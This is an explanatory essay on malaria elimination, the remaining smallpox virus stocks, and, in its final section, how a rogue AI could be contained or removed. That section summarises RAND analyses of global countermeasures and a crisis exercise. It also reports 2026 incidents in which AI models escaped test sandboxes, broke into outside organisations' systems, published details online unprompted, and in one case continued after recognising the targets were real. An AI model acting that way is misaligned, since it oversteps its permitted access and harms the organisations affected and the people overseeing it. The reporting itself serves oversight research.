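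Critics of the 1955 campaign feared that people would lose their immunity, but in this model losing it helps to keep malaria out, as long as the clinics work. According to Tague, Akilimali and colleagues (2026), in *Malaria Elimination in Suriname, Timor‐Leste and Georgia*, Georgia had eliminated malaria by the 1970s, but the disease came back in the 1990s after the Soviet Union dissolved and the health services collapsed. Cases peaked at over 400 a year in 2001–2002, and Georgia stopped transmission again by 2010.

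Travel patterns also favour elimination over low-level control. In more than half of the malarious countries that Smith and colleagues mapped, transmission was on average over 100 times higher in places more than four hours from a large town than in the towns. If a country still has ten local cases, they are probably in a remote area where malaria spreads easily, whereas ten cases imported after elimination will mostly be travellers arriving in cities, where it hardly spreads.

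Lasting changes in the mosquitoes could also explain some of the stability, but the evidence is patchy. DDT cleared *A. funestus* from much of its range in South Africa. After the country switched to pyrethroid insecticides, the species returned with resistance to them, and malaria returned too.

Smith and colleagues do not claim that one explanation fits every country. If they are right that elimination partly sustains itself, a malaria-free country with good clinics can stop most of its spraying while its neighbours still have malaria. It would then get much of the savings from eradication early, whereas a country that stopped vaccinating against smallpox remained at risk until the disease was gone everywhere. This would make eliminating malaria in one country a better investment than it would otherwise be, and worldwide eradication less necessary for countries that have already eliminated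 the disease.

### Would it hold in tropical Africa?

The 50 successful countries were not a random sample, because they had less malaria to begin with. The list may also leave out the countries that relapsed fastest, since a country normally has to stay free of malaria for three years before it counts as a success. Yukich and Chitnis (2017), in *Modelling the implications of stopping vector control for malaria control and elimination*, also point out that none of the 30 countries with data on later infections is in sub-Saharan Africa.

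Yukich and Chitnis tried to fill this gap with about 100,000 simulations, based mainly on western Kenya. In most of them, a programme handed out bed nets for nine years and then stopped. Malaria resurged within 20 years in 36 per cent of the runs where it had disappeared and in 95 per cent of the runs where it had not. That comparison is unfair, because three-quarters of the runs in the second group had no nets at all and malaria just continued.

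In the simulations, resurgence was much more likely where there had been more malaria before the nets. It happened in 22 per cent of all runs with 0.1 infectious bites per person a year at the start, and in 90 per cent of those with five. Five was the highest level simulated, but people in Tororo had been getting 310. The predicted risk fell below 25 per cent only where there had been less than one infectious bite per person a year, few imported cases and some active searching for infections.

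The 36 per cent in the simulations is well above the 8 per cent in the real countries. The two groups are too different for a strict comparison. But the simulations held housing, farming and income constant, while the real countries mostly grew richer, which suggests that development accounts for part of the stability that Smith and colleagues found. A poor, highly malarious country that eliminated malaria with nets and spraying alone should not expect to stop using them soon.

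### Malaria in 2024–2026

More countries are free of malaria than ever, yet the number of cases is rising. WHO's latest annual malaria report, published in December 2025, estimates 282 million cases in 2024, nine million more than in 2023, and 610,000 deaths. About 95 per cent of the deaths were in WHO's African region, mostly among children under five. Since 2015, cases have risen from 59 to 64 per 1,000 people at risk, according to WHO's briefing on the report, *World Malaria Report 2025* (2025). WHO's strategy had called for a fall to 18 by 2024.

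By October 2025, WHO had certified 47 countries and one territory as malaria-free, including Georgia, Suriname and Timor-Leste that year. Suriname's last difficulty was malaria among gold miners in the rainforest, many of them there illegally. Local workers gave them free tests and treatment without asking about their legal status. Timor-Leste had more than 223,000 cases in 2006, soon after a long war, and stopped transmission by 2021. Tague and colleagues give much of the credit to steady funding from the Global Fund, the main international funder of programmes against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria. Timor-Leste will be a useful test of whether elimination lasts in a poor tropical country, but it is an island state, like many of the earlier successes.

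Parasites and mosquitoes are meanwhile evolving around the main tools:

- **Drugs.** Artemisinin is the basis of modern malaria treatment. Parasites with partial resistance to it survive longer in the patient, and the cure then depends more on the second drug in the combination. Studies have confirmed such parasites in four African countries and suspect them in four more. In some places, including parts of Uganda, more than half of parasites carry mutations linked to resistance.
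- **Insecticides.** Of 53 countries that tested mosquitoes between 2020 and 2024, 48 confirmed resistance to pyrethroids, the standard insecticides for bed nets. Manufacturers have responded quickly. Nets with a second active ingredient made up 10 per cent of shipments to sub-Saharan Africa in 2019 and 84 per cent in 2024.
- **Tests.** In 42 countries, some parasites have lost a gene for the protein that the common rapid tests detect, so an infected patient can test negative.

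The tools still work. WHO estimates in *New tools saved a million lives from malaria last year* (2025) that control measures prevented 170 million cases and a million deaths in 2024. These figures indicate how much malaria could return if the measures lapsed.

Malaria programmes were short of money even before the recent cuts. The world spent $3.9 billion on malaria in 2024, 42 per cent of what WHO's strategy called for. International aid then fell by 21 per cent in 2025, largely because a few big donors cut back, though some American funding later resumed. Jaishree Raman, who runs a malaria laboratory at South Africa's National Institute for Communicable Diseases, writes in allAfrica's *Southern Africa* (2026) that the Global Fund's grants to countries for 2026–2028 are on average 18 per cent lower than before. Programmes now focus on protecting the people most likely to die, and paying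 for elimination is no longer a priority. This is a reasonable way to save lives with too little money, but it repeats the pattern of the 1960s and 1970s, when donors withdrew from countries with little malaria.

Cases have since risen in several countries, but not only because of the cuts. Zimbabwe had 65,399 cases in the first three months of 2026, almost twice as many as a year earlier, after severe floods. Namibia had 122,612 between January and early September. Its previous spraying campaign reached only about 40 per cent of the targeted households, against a recommended 85 per cent, and the health ministry blames low participation (Xinhua, *Malaria kills 122 in Namibia as cases top 122,000*, 2026). But in Burkina Faso, one of the worst-affected countries, reported cases fell by 32 per cent and deaths by 44 per cent between 2024 and 2025 (allAfrica, *Burkina Faso Records Dramatic Drop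 in Malaria Burden*, 2026). It is too early to say how many of the new cases the cuts have caused. *Africa Could See 146 Million More Malaria Cases if Funding Falls 30%* (Diarra, 2026) reports a projection of 397,000 additional deaths by 2030 from a deeper and longer cut.

### The dispute over a new campaign

In 2007 Bill and Melinda Gates called for malaria to be eradicated after all, and within a year the main international partnership against malaria had adopted the goal. Two expert groups later examined the goal and reported within weeks of each other in 2019.

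The *Lancet* Commission on malaria eradication, convened by the medical journal, argued that the world could eradicate malaria by 2050. It expected economic growth, urbanisation and wider use of existing tools to confine malaria to parts of equatorial Africa by then, and thought that better management, new tools and about $2 billion more a year would eliminate it there too. The commissioners thought a deadline was important because it would attract money and push researchers to produce the new tools in time. They also argued that controlling malaria indefinitely was riskier than trying to eradicate it, because resistance keeps making drugs and insecticides less effective.

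WHO's advisory group on malaria eradication agreed with the goal and found no biological barrier that ruled it out, but it refused to set a date. In its most optimistic projection with existing tools, Africa would still have 11 million cases in 2050. That would be about 96 per cent fewer than in 2024, which would be a great success for control but would not be eradication. The group feared that a second failed campaign would set back malaria work for decades, as the first had done. It wanted better tools, stronger health services and more research before anyone set a date.

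The economist Jeffrey Sachs has argued for large-scale malaria control, with rich countries helping to pay for it every year. In the 2000s he campaigned for free bed nets, effective drugs and trained community health workers for everyone at risk in Africa. He wanted to prevent nearly all deaths soon, without waiting for a way to stop transmission.

The commission and the advisory group disagreed less about malaria than about the effect of a deadline. The commission thought a deadline raises the chance of success (*p* in the decision rule for eradication) by bringing in money, while the advisory group thought it mainly increases the loss if eradication fails (*L*). Events since 2019 favour the advisory group's view. Incidence has risen instead of falling, the extra $2 billion has not arrived, and donors cut their spending while eradication was still the official goal. The smallpox programme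 did have a ten-year target, but it also had a vaccine that worked everywhere.

The commission's argument against permanent control is harder to dismiss. Sachs's approach saves the most lives soon, and in places like Tororo nothing better is available. But it needs donors who never lose interest, and in Uganda the gains disappeared quickly when spraying stopped or an insecticide failed. Where R0 is low and clinics are good, eliminating malaria leaves a country much less exposed to budget cuts. The evidence therefore supports eliminating malaria country by country where elimination is likely to last, funding control everywhere else, and investing in new tools, but it does not yet support a worldwide campaign with a target date.

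### What a vaccine or a gene drive would have to achieve

Existing vaccines protect young children from illness but do little to stop transmission. Ghana, Kenya and Malawi began using the first one, RTS,S, in selected areas in 2019. Among children of eligible age, deaths from all causes except injury fell by 13 per cent and hospital admissions for severe malaria by 22 per cent. By late 2025, 24 countries had introduced a malaria vaccine. Vaccination is valuable for control, but older children and adults also infect mosquitoes, and protection wanes after a few years.

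To eradicate malaria, a vaccine would have to stop people from passing it on. How many people it must protect depends on how much other measures have already reduced transmission. The table uses the median African R0 of 115.

| Cut in transmission from other measures | R before vaccination | Share of people the vaccine must stop from transmitting |
|---|---|---|
| None | 115 | 99.1% |
| 90% | 11.5 | 91% |
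| 98% | 2.3 | 57% |
| 99% | 1.15 | 13% |

The 90 per cent row is roughly what spraying achieved in Garki. At that level, a vaccine would have to work in nine out of ten people of every age, and protect them for years, because if doses were yearly, each round would again miss some households. In the areas that first used RTS,S, 33 to 53 per cent of children received all four doses. A much weaker vaccine could be enough if other measures had already cut transmission by 98 or 99 per cent, but those measures would have to continue until malaria was gone.

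A gene drive might remove the need for repeated rounds. An ordinary gene passes to half of a mosquito's offspring. A gene drive copies itself from one chromosome to its partner, so nearly all the offspring inherit it. It can therefore spread through a population even if it harms the mosquitoes. One kind stops mosquitoes from carrying the parasite. Another makes females infertile, and in 2018 researchers at Imperial College London put a drive of this kind into caged populations of *A. gambiae*. It spread to every mosquito within 7 to 11 generations, and the populations collapsed.

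Unlike nets or spraying, a successful gene drive would lower R0 itself, and it could reach villages that no spraying team visits. But it would have to work in every important carrier. If *A. funestus* accounted for a tenth of transmission where R0 is 115, eliminating all the other species would still leave an R0 of 11.5. In Tororo, *A. funestus* took over within a few years. The drive would also have to spread faster than resistance to it. A mosquito with a mutation where the drive inserts itself would keep its fertility, and its descendants would multiply just as DDT-resistant mosquitoes did.

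Governments would also have to agree, because gene-drive mosquitoes will cross borders. In August 2025 Burkina Faso's military government stopped the work of Target Malaria, the leading gene-drive research project in Africa, shortly after the project released genetically modified mosquitoes, even though these did not carry a gene drive.

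## Is an eradicated disease gone for good?

Nobody is known to have caught smallpox since 1978. The disease cannot come back by itself, because the virus lived only in people and no chain of infection survived. But two laboratories still keep the virus, and advances in biology may allow somebody to make it again. The end of vaccination has also left most people without protection against related viruses such as mpox (formerly monkeypox).

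### From 75 laboratories to two

In 1975 WHO began asking governments and 823 virus laboratories whether they held smallpox virus. About 75 laboratories did, often as a frozen sample to compare with suspicious cases. By July 1977, 57 of them had destroyed their stocks or handed them over. A few directors told WHO in good faith that they had none, but later found some.

By the end of 1983 the only known stocks of smallpox virus were at CDC in Atlanta and at a research institute in Moscow. In 1994 Russia moved its collection to VECTOR, a state virology centre in Siberia. According to the Institute of Medicine's *Assessment of Future Scientific Needs for Live Variola Virus* (1999), Atlanta had about 450 samples and VECTOR 120.

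WHO-led teams inspect each site every two years. They visited VECTOR in November 2025 and Atlanta in April and May 2026, where, according to WHO (2026), they found nothing that needed immediate correction. The United States had left WHO by then. A 2026 letter published by the Office of Senator Kaine warned that leaving would weaken security, because WHO sets the standards for both sites and governs their inspection. The Atlanta inspection still went ahead, but because the United States is no longer a member, WHO now depends on the US government's goodwill.

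### The last death from smallpox

Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham in England, fell ill with smallpox on 11 August 1978, ten months after the last natural case. A doctor mistook her rash for a drug reaction, and nobody diagnosed smallpox until 24 August. Parker died on 11 September. Health staff had vaccinated her mother on the day of the diagnosis. Her mother also caught the disease but recovered. The staff traced, isolated and vaccinated Parker's other contacts, and nobody else fell ill.

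Parker worked on the floor above a smallpox laboratory. The university regularly vaccinated people who worked in or near the laboratory, but not everybody upstairs, and Parker was last vaccinated in 1966. Shooter, who headed the official inquiry, wrote in *Report of the Investigation into the Cause of the 1978 Birmingham Smallpox* (1980) that the virus had most probably travelled up a service duct into a room where Parker often used the telephone. At the university's trial for breaking safety law, experts argued that this route was highly improbable, and the magistrates dismissed the case. There is general agreement that the virus came from the laboratory, but nobody knows how it reached Parker.

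Such accidents had happened before. In 1973 an infection that began in a London laboratory led to two deaths. In 1966 an outbreak of the milder form of smallpox infected 73 people in and around Birmingham. The first was probably a photographer who worked in the studio where Parker later worked. Shooter found no sign that anyone had held a formal inquiry at the time.

The last death from smallpox probably resulted from research into whether eradication would last. The Birmingham laboratory was studying "whitepox" viruses, which looked identical to smallpox virus but had apparently come from monkeys and rodents. If smallpox had an animal host, it could return at any time. Later work showed that the whitepox viruses were almost certainly ordinary smallpox virus that had contaminated other samples in the laboratory.

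Henry Bedson, who ran the laboratory, took his own life while in quarantine. The case changed the minds of other laboratory directors, and by the end of 1979 five of the eight European laboratories that still had the virus had given it up.

### Copies that nobody had counted

WHO could collect only the stocks it knew about. Before vaccination, healers in many countries protected people by infecting them with material from a smallpox patient. Some healers in northern China were still storing such material in the 1960s, and it set off outbreaks between 1962 and 1965. The first came about six years after the last reported cases in the area. WHO learned of these outbreaks only in 1984, four years after the World Health Assembly had accepted that smallpox was gone. Health authorities in China had ended the practice by then, and such material does not stay infectious for decades outside a freezer.

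Forgotten laboratory samples last much longer. In 1979 smallpox virus turned up in laboratories in California and Tanzania. In 2014 a researcher found 16 old vials in a storage room at the US National Institutes of Health, near Washington. They seem to have dated from the 1950s, according to Relias Media's *Live smallpox long forgotten at the NIH*. According to WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2019), tests at CDC found live virus in six of them, including one previously unrecorded strain, and staff destroyed all the vials in front of witnesses. Outside reviewers found that no single person had been responsible for the room and its contents (quoted in The Scientist's *Smallpox Kerfuffle Reveals Biosecurity Problems*). Every appeal since 1976 to hand over stocks had missed these vials, even though the United States strongly supported the campaign.

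### The dispute over the last stocks

WHO's member states have agreed several times that the remaining virus should be destroyed, but have always put it off.

| Year | Decision |
|---|---|
| 1986, 1990 | WHO's expert committee favours destruction once scientists have made enough progress in recording the virus's genome |
| 1994 | The committee votes unanimously for destruction, and most members propose June 1996 |
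| 1996 | The World Health Assembly postpones it to June 1999 |
| 1999 | Five of nine committee members want immediate destruction, two want a review after five years, and two want to keep the virus; the Assembly postpones again |
| 2011 | The Assembly repeats that the stocks should be destroyed, but sets no date |
| 2024 | The Assembly endorses keeping the virus for research |

The WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)* page gives 2029 as the latest date for the next review.

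The main argument for keeping the virus is that researchers need it to develop drugs. There are no smallpox patients to test a drug on, and tests with related viruses in animals can mislead. The Institute of Medicine cites a drug that works against cytomegalovirus in people but not in mice or guinea pigs. With the live virus, researchers can at least check whether a drug stops smallpox virus itself in cells. In 2018 American regulators approved the first smallpox drug, tecovirimat. Since a virus can become resistant to one drug, most of WHO's advisers want a second that works in a different way. Some scientists also object to deliberately destroying a species, and to losing material that might explain how viruses cause disease in people.

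On the other side, many countries that had smallpox most recently and most fear its return argue that no research is worth the risk of an escape, and that this risk continues for as long as anyone keeps the virus. If each laboratory had a chance of one in 1,000 per year of infecting somebody outside, 75 laboratories would have a 98 per cent chance of causing at least one infection over 50 years, while two laboratories would have about a 10 per cent chance. Closing the other laboratories removed most of the danger, but 10 per cent is still a high risk for a disease that killed millions.

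The scientific need for live smallpox virus has also shrunk. In 2018 most of WHO's advisers saw no need for it in developing safer vaccines, beyond the studies already approved, but they were divided over whether diagnostic tests required it. According to the National Academies' *Future State of Smallpox Medical Countermeasures* (2024), tests that detect a virus's genetic material can be developed without live virus. The People's Health Movement, a network of health activists, cites these views in *Smallpox eradication* and has repeatedly called for the stocks to be destroyed.

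In 1995, advisers to the American government wrote that if nobody gave the research enough priority to finish it within three to five years, neither the research nor the virus was needed. That was a sensible standard, and thirty-one years later the research is still going on. It has produced an approved drug, tecovirimat, but it is unclear how much good the drug would do. The European Union and Britain approved it for mpox as well in 2022, yet WHO's *Development of optimized standard of care guidelines for mpox*, from a meeting in June 2025, states that no effective antiviral treatment for mpox exists. Work on vaccines and tests is therefore a weak reason to keep the virus, and work on drugs is only a moderately strong one.

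### What the genome changed

The expert committee had wanted a record of the genome so that science would lose less when the virus was destroyed. By the end of the 1990s, scientists had the complete sequence of one strain and nearly complete sequences of two more. PHM calls it ironic that destroying the virus in 1996 would have prevented any risk of re-creation, since nobody had yet sequenced it. This seems wrong. The committee had reviewed the progress of sequencing in 1994, before it voted for destruction, so destroying the stocks in 1996 would probably not have destroyed the sequence information.

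For years the information seemed harmless without the virus. Then, in 2016, researchers told WHO's advisers that they had made horsepox virus, a relative of smallpox virus, in a laboratory. They published the work in January 2018. According to Tournier and Kononchik (2021), in *Virus Eradication and Synthetic Biology*, horsepox had disappeared in the 1970s, and the researchers wanted to develop a smallpox vaccine. Several journals published severe criticism. Other researchers had re-created poliovirus in 2002 and the 1918 influenza virus in 2005, but horsepox is much closer to smallpox.

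WHO had asked a group of independent experts about this risk even before the horsepox work became known. According to WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2016), they concluded in 2015 that the risk of smallpox returning had increased, and that making the virus would become easier and cheaper. WHO's recommendations forbid anyone to try to make the virus, and forbid every laboratory except the two repositories to hold more than a fifth of its DNA. These recommendations bind a laboratory only where the government has written them into national law.

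Both sides of the dispute over the smallpox stocks can cite the possibility of synthesizing the virus. Destroying the stocks would give less assurance that the virus is gone than it would have in 1996, and drugs and tests are worth having if somebody might re-create it. But scientists who fear losing the virus forever also have less reason to worry than they did then, because a future generation with a compelling reason could make it again. Destroying the stocks would still end the risk of an accident at the two repositories.

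Tournier and Kononchik conclude that no disease-causing organism can be fully eradicated any more. That is too strong if eradication means ending infection, because people no longer catch smallpox. It is more accurate if eradication means extinction, which now requires controlling what people know and can do, as well as destroying every sample.

### Three separate tasks

Keeping a disease away for good involves ending transmission, destroying stored copies of the pathogen and preventing anyone from re-creating it. A programme can succeed at one of these tasks and fail at another, mainly because they differ in how the results can be checked.

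| Task | How to check it | Smallpox in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| End transmission | Search for cases, because a surviving chain of infection keeps producing them | Done |
| Destroy stored copies | Witness the destruction of known copies; unknown ones give no sign | Two known collections remain |
| Prevent re-creation | Watch for attempts; there is never a final check | Depends on laws and on people keeping to them |

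WHO's commissions could be confident that transmission had ended because each further month without a case made a hidden outbreak less likely. A vial of virus in a freezer infects nobody, so searching for patients will not find it, and it can go unnoticed for sixty years. A stored copy of an AI model is similar in this respect. Preventing re-creation is harder still and resembles disease control more than eradication, because it has to continue for as long as the knowledge of how to do it exists.

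Still, ending transmission brought most of the benefit, because nobody suffers from smallpox now. Stored or synthesized virus could start a new outbreak, but health workers could contain it, as they did in Birmingham.

### The price of stopping vaccination

Smallpox vaccine also protected people against related viruses. Medical Brief lists several to which people have become susceptible since vaccination ended, including mpox and borealpox, a virus first found in Alaska. Mpox spreads to people from wild animals in Africa and can then pass from person to person. In 1978, when doctors knew of only about thirty human cases, Shooter wrote that mpox was thought unable to establish itself in people.

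WHO (2025) counts 124,753 confirmed mpox cases and 272 deaths in 128 countries from 2022 to 2024. From mid-2024 the Democratic Republic of the Congo also reported about 2,000 suspected cases a week. WHO declared an international emergency in August 2024 over new strains that were spreading steadily between people in Africa. Most cases in the year to June 2025 were still in Africa, according to ReliefWeb, and outbreaks continued to reach other regions during 2025.

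Older figures allow a rough estimate of how much of this could be due to falling immunity. Between 1982 and 1984, soon after vaccination had ended, investigators in parts of what is now the Democratic Republic of the Congo found 210 human cases and traced 144 of them to animals. If the other 66 people caught it from other people, each case led on average to 66/210, or about 0.31, further cases. Since R = R0 × (1 − *p*), the estimate of R0, the value of R when nobody is immune, depends on the share *p* of people who were immune at the time.

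| Share immune in 1982–1984 | R with nobody immune |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.6 |
| 69% | 1.0 |
| 80% | 1.6 |

The smallpox programme usually aimed for vaccination scars on 80 per cent of people, so the share who had them may well have been between 50 and 80 per cent. If so, falling immunity could have raised R from 0.31 to near 1, which would allow long chains of infection and perhaps lasting spread. The estimate is crude because investigators can mistake the source of a case, and because the unvaccinated were mostly small children who lived together.

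Lower immunity probably made large mpox outbreaks possible, while close contact and new strains determined where they happened. Falling immunity alone does not explain when and where mpox spread. Immunity had been declining everywhere for four decades when the disease suddenly reached Europe and the Americas in 2022. Most younger adults and children there had never had the smallpox vaccine, yet mpox spread mainly through sexual networks, chiefly among men who have sex with men, and did not spread widely in schools or offices. The virus also changed, and new strains appeared in Africa.

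This drawback of eradication is small compared with the deaths that smallpox used to cause every year, even if many mpox deaths in Africa go unrecorded. Vaccinating everybody again would also do harm, because the old vaccine occasionally killed people. Health services can instead offer newer, safer vaccines to the people most at risk of mpox.

The same loss of immunity would make a return of smallpox more dangerous than it was in 1978. In 2019 countries held an estimated 600 to 700 million doses of smallpox vaccine, far too few for everyone. WHO's advisers would give it only to patients' contacts, the health workers who respond first, and laboratory staff who handle samples, much as the containment teams did in the 1970s.

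## What means exist for removing or containing a rogue AI?

A developer can switch off a rogue AI that runs only on the developer's machines. Once the AI has copied itself to computers in many countries, no known measure would reliably remove every copy, and the measures with the widest reach would do enormous damage. AI models accessed outside computers without permission several times in 2026, but in the published accounts they were working on tasks people had set them.

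### What a copy consists of

An AI is rogue only if it is outside human control, and *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) uses the same criterion. A model that does harm during a test but stops when the engineers end the test is not rogue, because they still control it.

A running copy of an AI consists of weights, software and hardware. The weights are numbers, set during training, that hold what the model has learned. The software loads the weights and, in an AI agent, carries out actions such as running commands or opening web pages. The hardware is chips with enough memory to hold the weights and enough speed to use them.

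A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, is a one-terabyte file. It fits on a portable drive and takes a little over two hours to send at one gigabit per second. Running the model takes at least ten chips working closely together, if each has 100 gigabytes of memory. A copy can therefore be stored almost anywhere, but few places have the equipment to run a large model, though smaller models need much less.

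An agent can also do harm on a computer that holds no copy of it, by sending commands over the network while its weights stay in the developer's data centre. Shutting down that data centre stops the agent no matter how many outside systems it has reached, but ordinary programs it left on those systems may keep running.

### One developer's machines or many countries

A rogue AI confined to one developer can still be dangerous. In a 2026 risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, the American developer Anthropic considers an AI that uses its access inside an organisation to tamper with systems or decisions, for example by altering the results of safety research. Staff might not notice for a long time, but they control the power, the network connections and the stored weights, so they can shut the AI down once they notice.

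If the AI has spread, its copies run on machines that belong to many owners, who answer to different governments and may not know the copies are there. Nobody has a list of the machines. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the American research organisation RAND, examined this situation in November 2025.

Vermeer's paper covers only three options, all technical measures that could reach the whole world and that the United States might carry out alone at short notice. It assumes that the AI has spread worldwide, or soon will, and is about to cause a catastrophe. It leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, as well as attempts to deter, coerce or persuade the AI. It also leaves out physical strikes on power stations and computing centres, because they would be hard to carry out on a global scale.

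### A nuclear pulse from space

A nuclear weapon detonated high above the Earth produces an electromagnetic pulse, which induces damaging voltages in wires and circuits on the ground. The aim would be to destroy the electronics the AI runs on.

The pulse is strongest over a fairly small area. Vermeer estimates that each detonation would produce a field close to full strength over about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering the contiguous United States would take 50 to 100 detonations, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150. The detonations would have to be spaced out because the atmosphere needs an unknown amount of time to recover after each one.

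Buildings also weaken the pulse. Metal siding without windows reduces it tenfold, and large computing centres may be especially well shielded. The only way to find out how much equipment would survive is to set off a real pulse.

The damage to everyone else would be more certain. The pulse could wreck power grids and telecommunications across whole countries, and other nuclear powers might mistake the detonations for a first strike and retaliate. If the AI then restored itself from backups, people would have to fight it without electricity or telephones. Vermeer concludes that the pulse may not be viable. If the authorities know where the copies are, they can cut the power there instead. Otherwise, they would have to black out much of the world and hope no copy was elsewhere.

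### Shutting down the internet

Cutting the internet would stop copies of a rogue AI from spreading further or coordinating with one another. One way is through the routing system, in which networks exchange information about which paths lead where. If the largest networks withdrew this information, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable. But the American government would need to control almost all of these networks at once, and most are probably based abroad.

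The directory that turns website names into numerical addresses is an easier target. Twelve organisations run its 13 root servers. Nine are based in the United States, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. But many other computers keep copies of the directory, so most lookups would keep working for about a day after the root servers shut down. Software can also use numerical addresses directly. Vermeer calls the directory "a solution to a human problem" and doubts that losing it would hinder a capable AI much.

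Governments could also disconnect the internet's physical links. The world has more than 1,000 exchange points where networks meet, and more than 600 active or planned submarine cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but private links and satellites would remain.

Any of these shutdowns would also disrupt banks, emergency services, traffic control, armed forces and the control systems of power and water plants. Even a complete shutdown would only contain the AI, since every copy would keep running on its own machine. People would then have to find and remove the copies without using the internet.

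### AI tools against a rogue AI

Vermeer's third option is to release specialised AI programs. One kind, "digital vermin", would copy itself onto as many machines as possible and use up the computing power that the rogue AI needs. The other, "hunter/killer AI", would search for and delete the rogue AI's copies. The hunter/killer is the only option in the paper designed to remove the AI while leaving the world's infrastructure intact.

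Neither the vermin nor the hunter/killer exists. Both would have to break into computers and stay there, and the vermin would also have to change themselves faster than the rogue AI could counter them. Designers could build in a switch to turn the vermin off afterwards, but the rogue AI might find the switch and use it. Control is also a problem for a hunter/killer, which might be too weak to win if humans controlled it tightly and might become a second rogue AI if they didn't. Its operators could give it whole data centres, though, while the rogue AI might have to rely on machines it had broken into.

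Vermeer thinks the AI tools are more likely to work than cutting the internet or using the pulse, though still highly speculative. The paper suggests starting with the AI tools, then cutting the internet, and keeping the pulse as a last resort. The order matters because a hunter/killer AI needs a working network to reach its targets.

The paper concludes that existing tools may offer no effective solution, so governments should plan together in advance and, above all, prevent such a crisis. This is a preliminary assessment by one analyst, Vermeer, without simulations or tests. The pessimistic conclusion applies mainly to one country acting alone in a hurry. Vermeer expects that prior coordination would allow many local and national responses at once, with far less damage.

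### More local measures

Most of the local measures are ordinary tools of computer security. The table lists them with the three global options.

| Measure | What it does | What it leaves behind |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the power to a data centre | Ends the running copies there | Stored copies, and copies elsewhere |
| Isolate a data centre or network | Contains the copies inside it | Those copies, still running |
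| Revoke accounts, passwords and keys | Contains the AI by cutting its access to systems and rented computing power | Copies on machines it controls by other means |
| Patch vulnerable systems | Contains the AI by closing routes to new machines | Copies already in place |
| Wipe infected machines and restore them | Removes the copies on them | Copies that nobody has found |
| Track advanced chips | Shows where large models could run | Stored copies and small models |
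| Electromagnetic pulse | Destroys some of the hardware | Shielded machines and backups |
| Internet shutdown | Contains copies by separating them | Every copy |
| Digital vermin | Contains the AI by using up computing power | Stored copies, and the vermin |
| Hunter/killer AI | Removes the copies it can find | Copies offline, and perhaps the hunter |

A clean-up has to be almost perfect to remove a widespread AI. Suppose that 1,000 machines each hold a copy and that the clean-up has a 99 per cent chance of succeeding on each machine. On average ten copies survive, and the chance that none does is about 1 in 23,000. If the success rate per machine rises to 99.99 per cent, the chance of removing every copy is about 90 per cent. These figures assume that somebody knows about all 1,000 machines and that the AI isn't copying itself to new ones in the meantime, so teams would need to revoke access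 and patch systems first.

Stopping an AI before it leaves the developer's machines is much easier than removing it afterwards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an automatic monitor that watches for models trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. The monitor blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human.

Others would put more effort into protecting the likely targets. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, points out that well-defended infrastructure would also help against an AI that obeys a criminal or a hostile state. A developer's own controls on its AI don't protect against an attack by that developer.

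### The Robot Insurgency exercise

All these measures require officials to recognise what is attacking them. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise that began without identifying the attacker. In each two-hour run, 11 to 14 people played the senior members of the US National Security Council, with a facilitator as the National Security Advisor, and had to agree on advice for the president.

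In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, a week later, the players learn that the attackers are AI agents that nobody controls. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun to take over factories. Their motives are unknown, and they do not communicate.

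In the first turn, the players' advice depended on whom they suspected. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they needed China's help at once to lock down networks. A government could hardly mobilise against China and cooperate closely with it in the same week, so one that guessed wrong might be unable to switch to the response it needed.

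The players therefore looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible. These included strengthening critical infrastructure's defences, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and preparing to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. They wanted to shut down only the riskiest systems, but doubted that the government knew which ones those were or could reach the companies that ran them. Many of the machines might also be imported, so foreign manufacturers would have to help.

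In the second turn, all four groups called for international cooperation, including with China, and wanted a private channel to Beijing set up before any crisis. They also wanted to counterattack but did not know how. Their ideas ranged from isolating a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. One group noticed that the AI would probably have compromised the telephone and computer networks needed to organise any of this.

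An exercise like this can reveal questions that planners have overlooked and conflicts between sensible responses, but not how likely such an attack is or whether a given measure would stop it. Many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible, but in the scenario the AI had already spread around the world before they could act. The players were also not told who the attacker was, which helps explain why every group found attribution important.

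The choice of players also limits what the exercise can show. About two-thirds of the 50 players were analysts from RAND and other research organisations. All of them played American officials, so the exercise gives no evidence on whether China would cooperate. The finding that the responses to different attackers are incompatible is more robust, because it follows from the responses themselves and not from who the players were.

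### What AI systems did in 2026

Tech Newsday's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing* (2026) reports that testers told Claude Mythos Preview to try to escape a restricted environment, and that it did so and reached the internet. The researcher in charge learned of the escape from an unexpected email the model sent. The model also published details of its actions online without being told to.

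That summer, two AI companies revealed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems without being asked to. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs, and its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three outside organisations.

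These runs were hacking exercises against fictional targets. The models were told they had no internet access, but by mistake they did, and they treated the real systems they found as part of the exercise. When signs appeared that the targets were real, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that they were and continued. Claude Mythos 5 considered the possibility but wrongly concluded that it was still in a simulation. The newest model, an internal research model, stopped. Anthropic warns against reading much into three isolated incidents.

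According to Anthropic, Claude did not copy itself out or try to escape in any of these incidents, and there was no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own. That is reassuring about the models' behavior, but it is little evidence of whether they could have copied themselves, because the exercises gave them no reason to. Even after breaking into a computer, a large model would need its weights, suitable chips and a way to avoid discovery to run a copy there.

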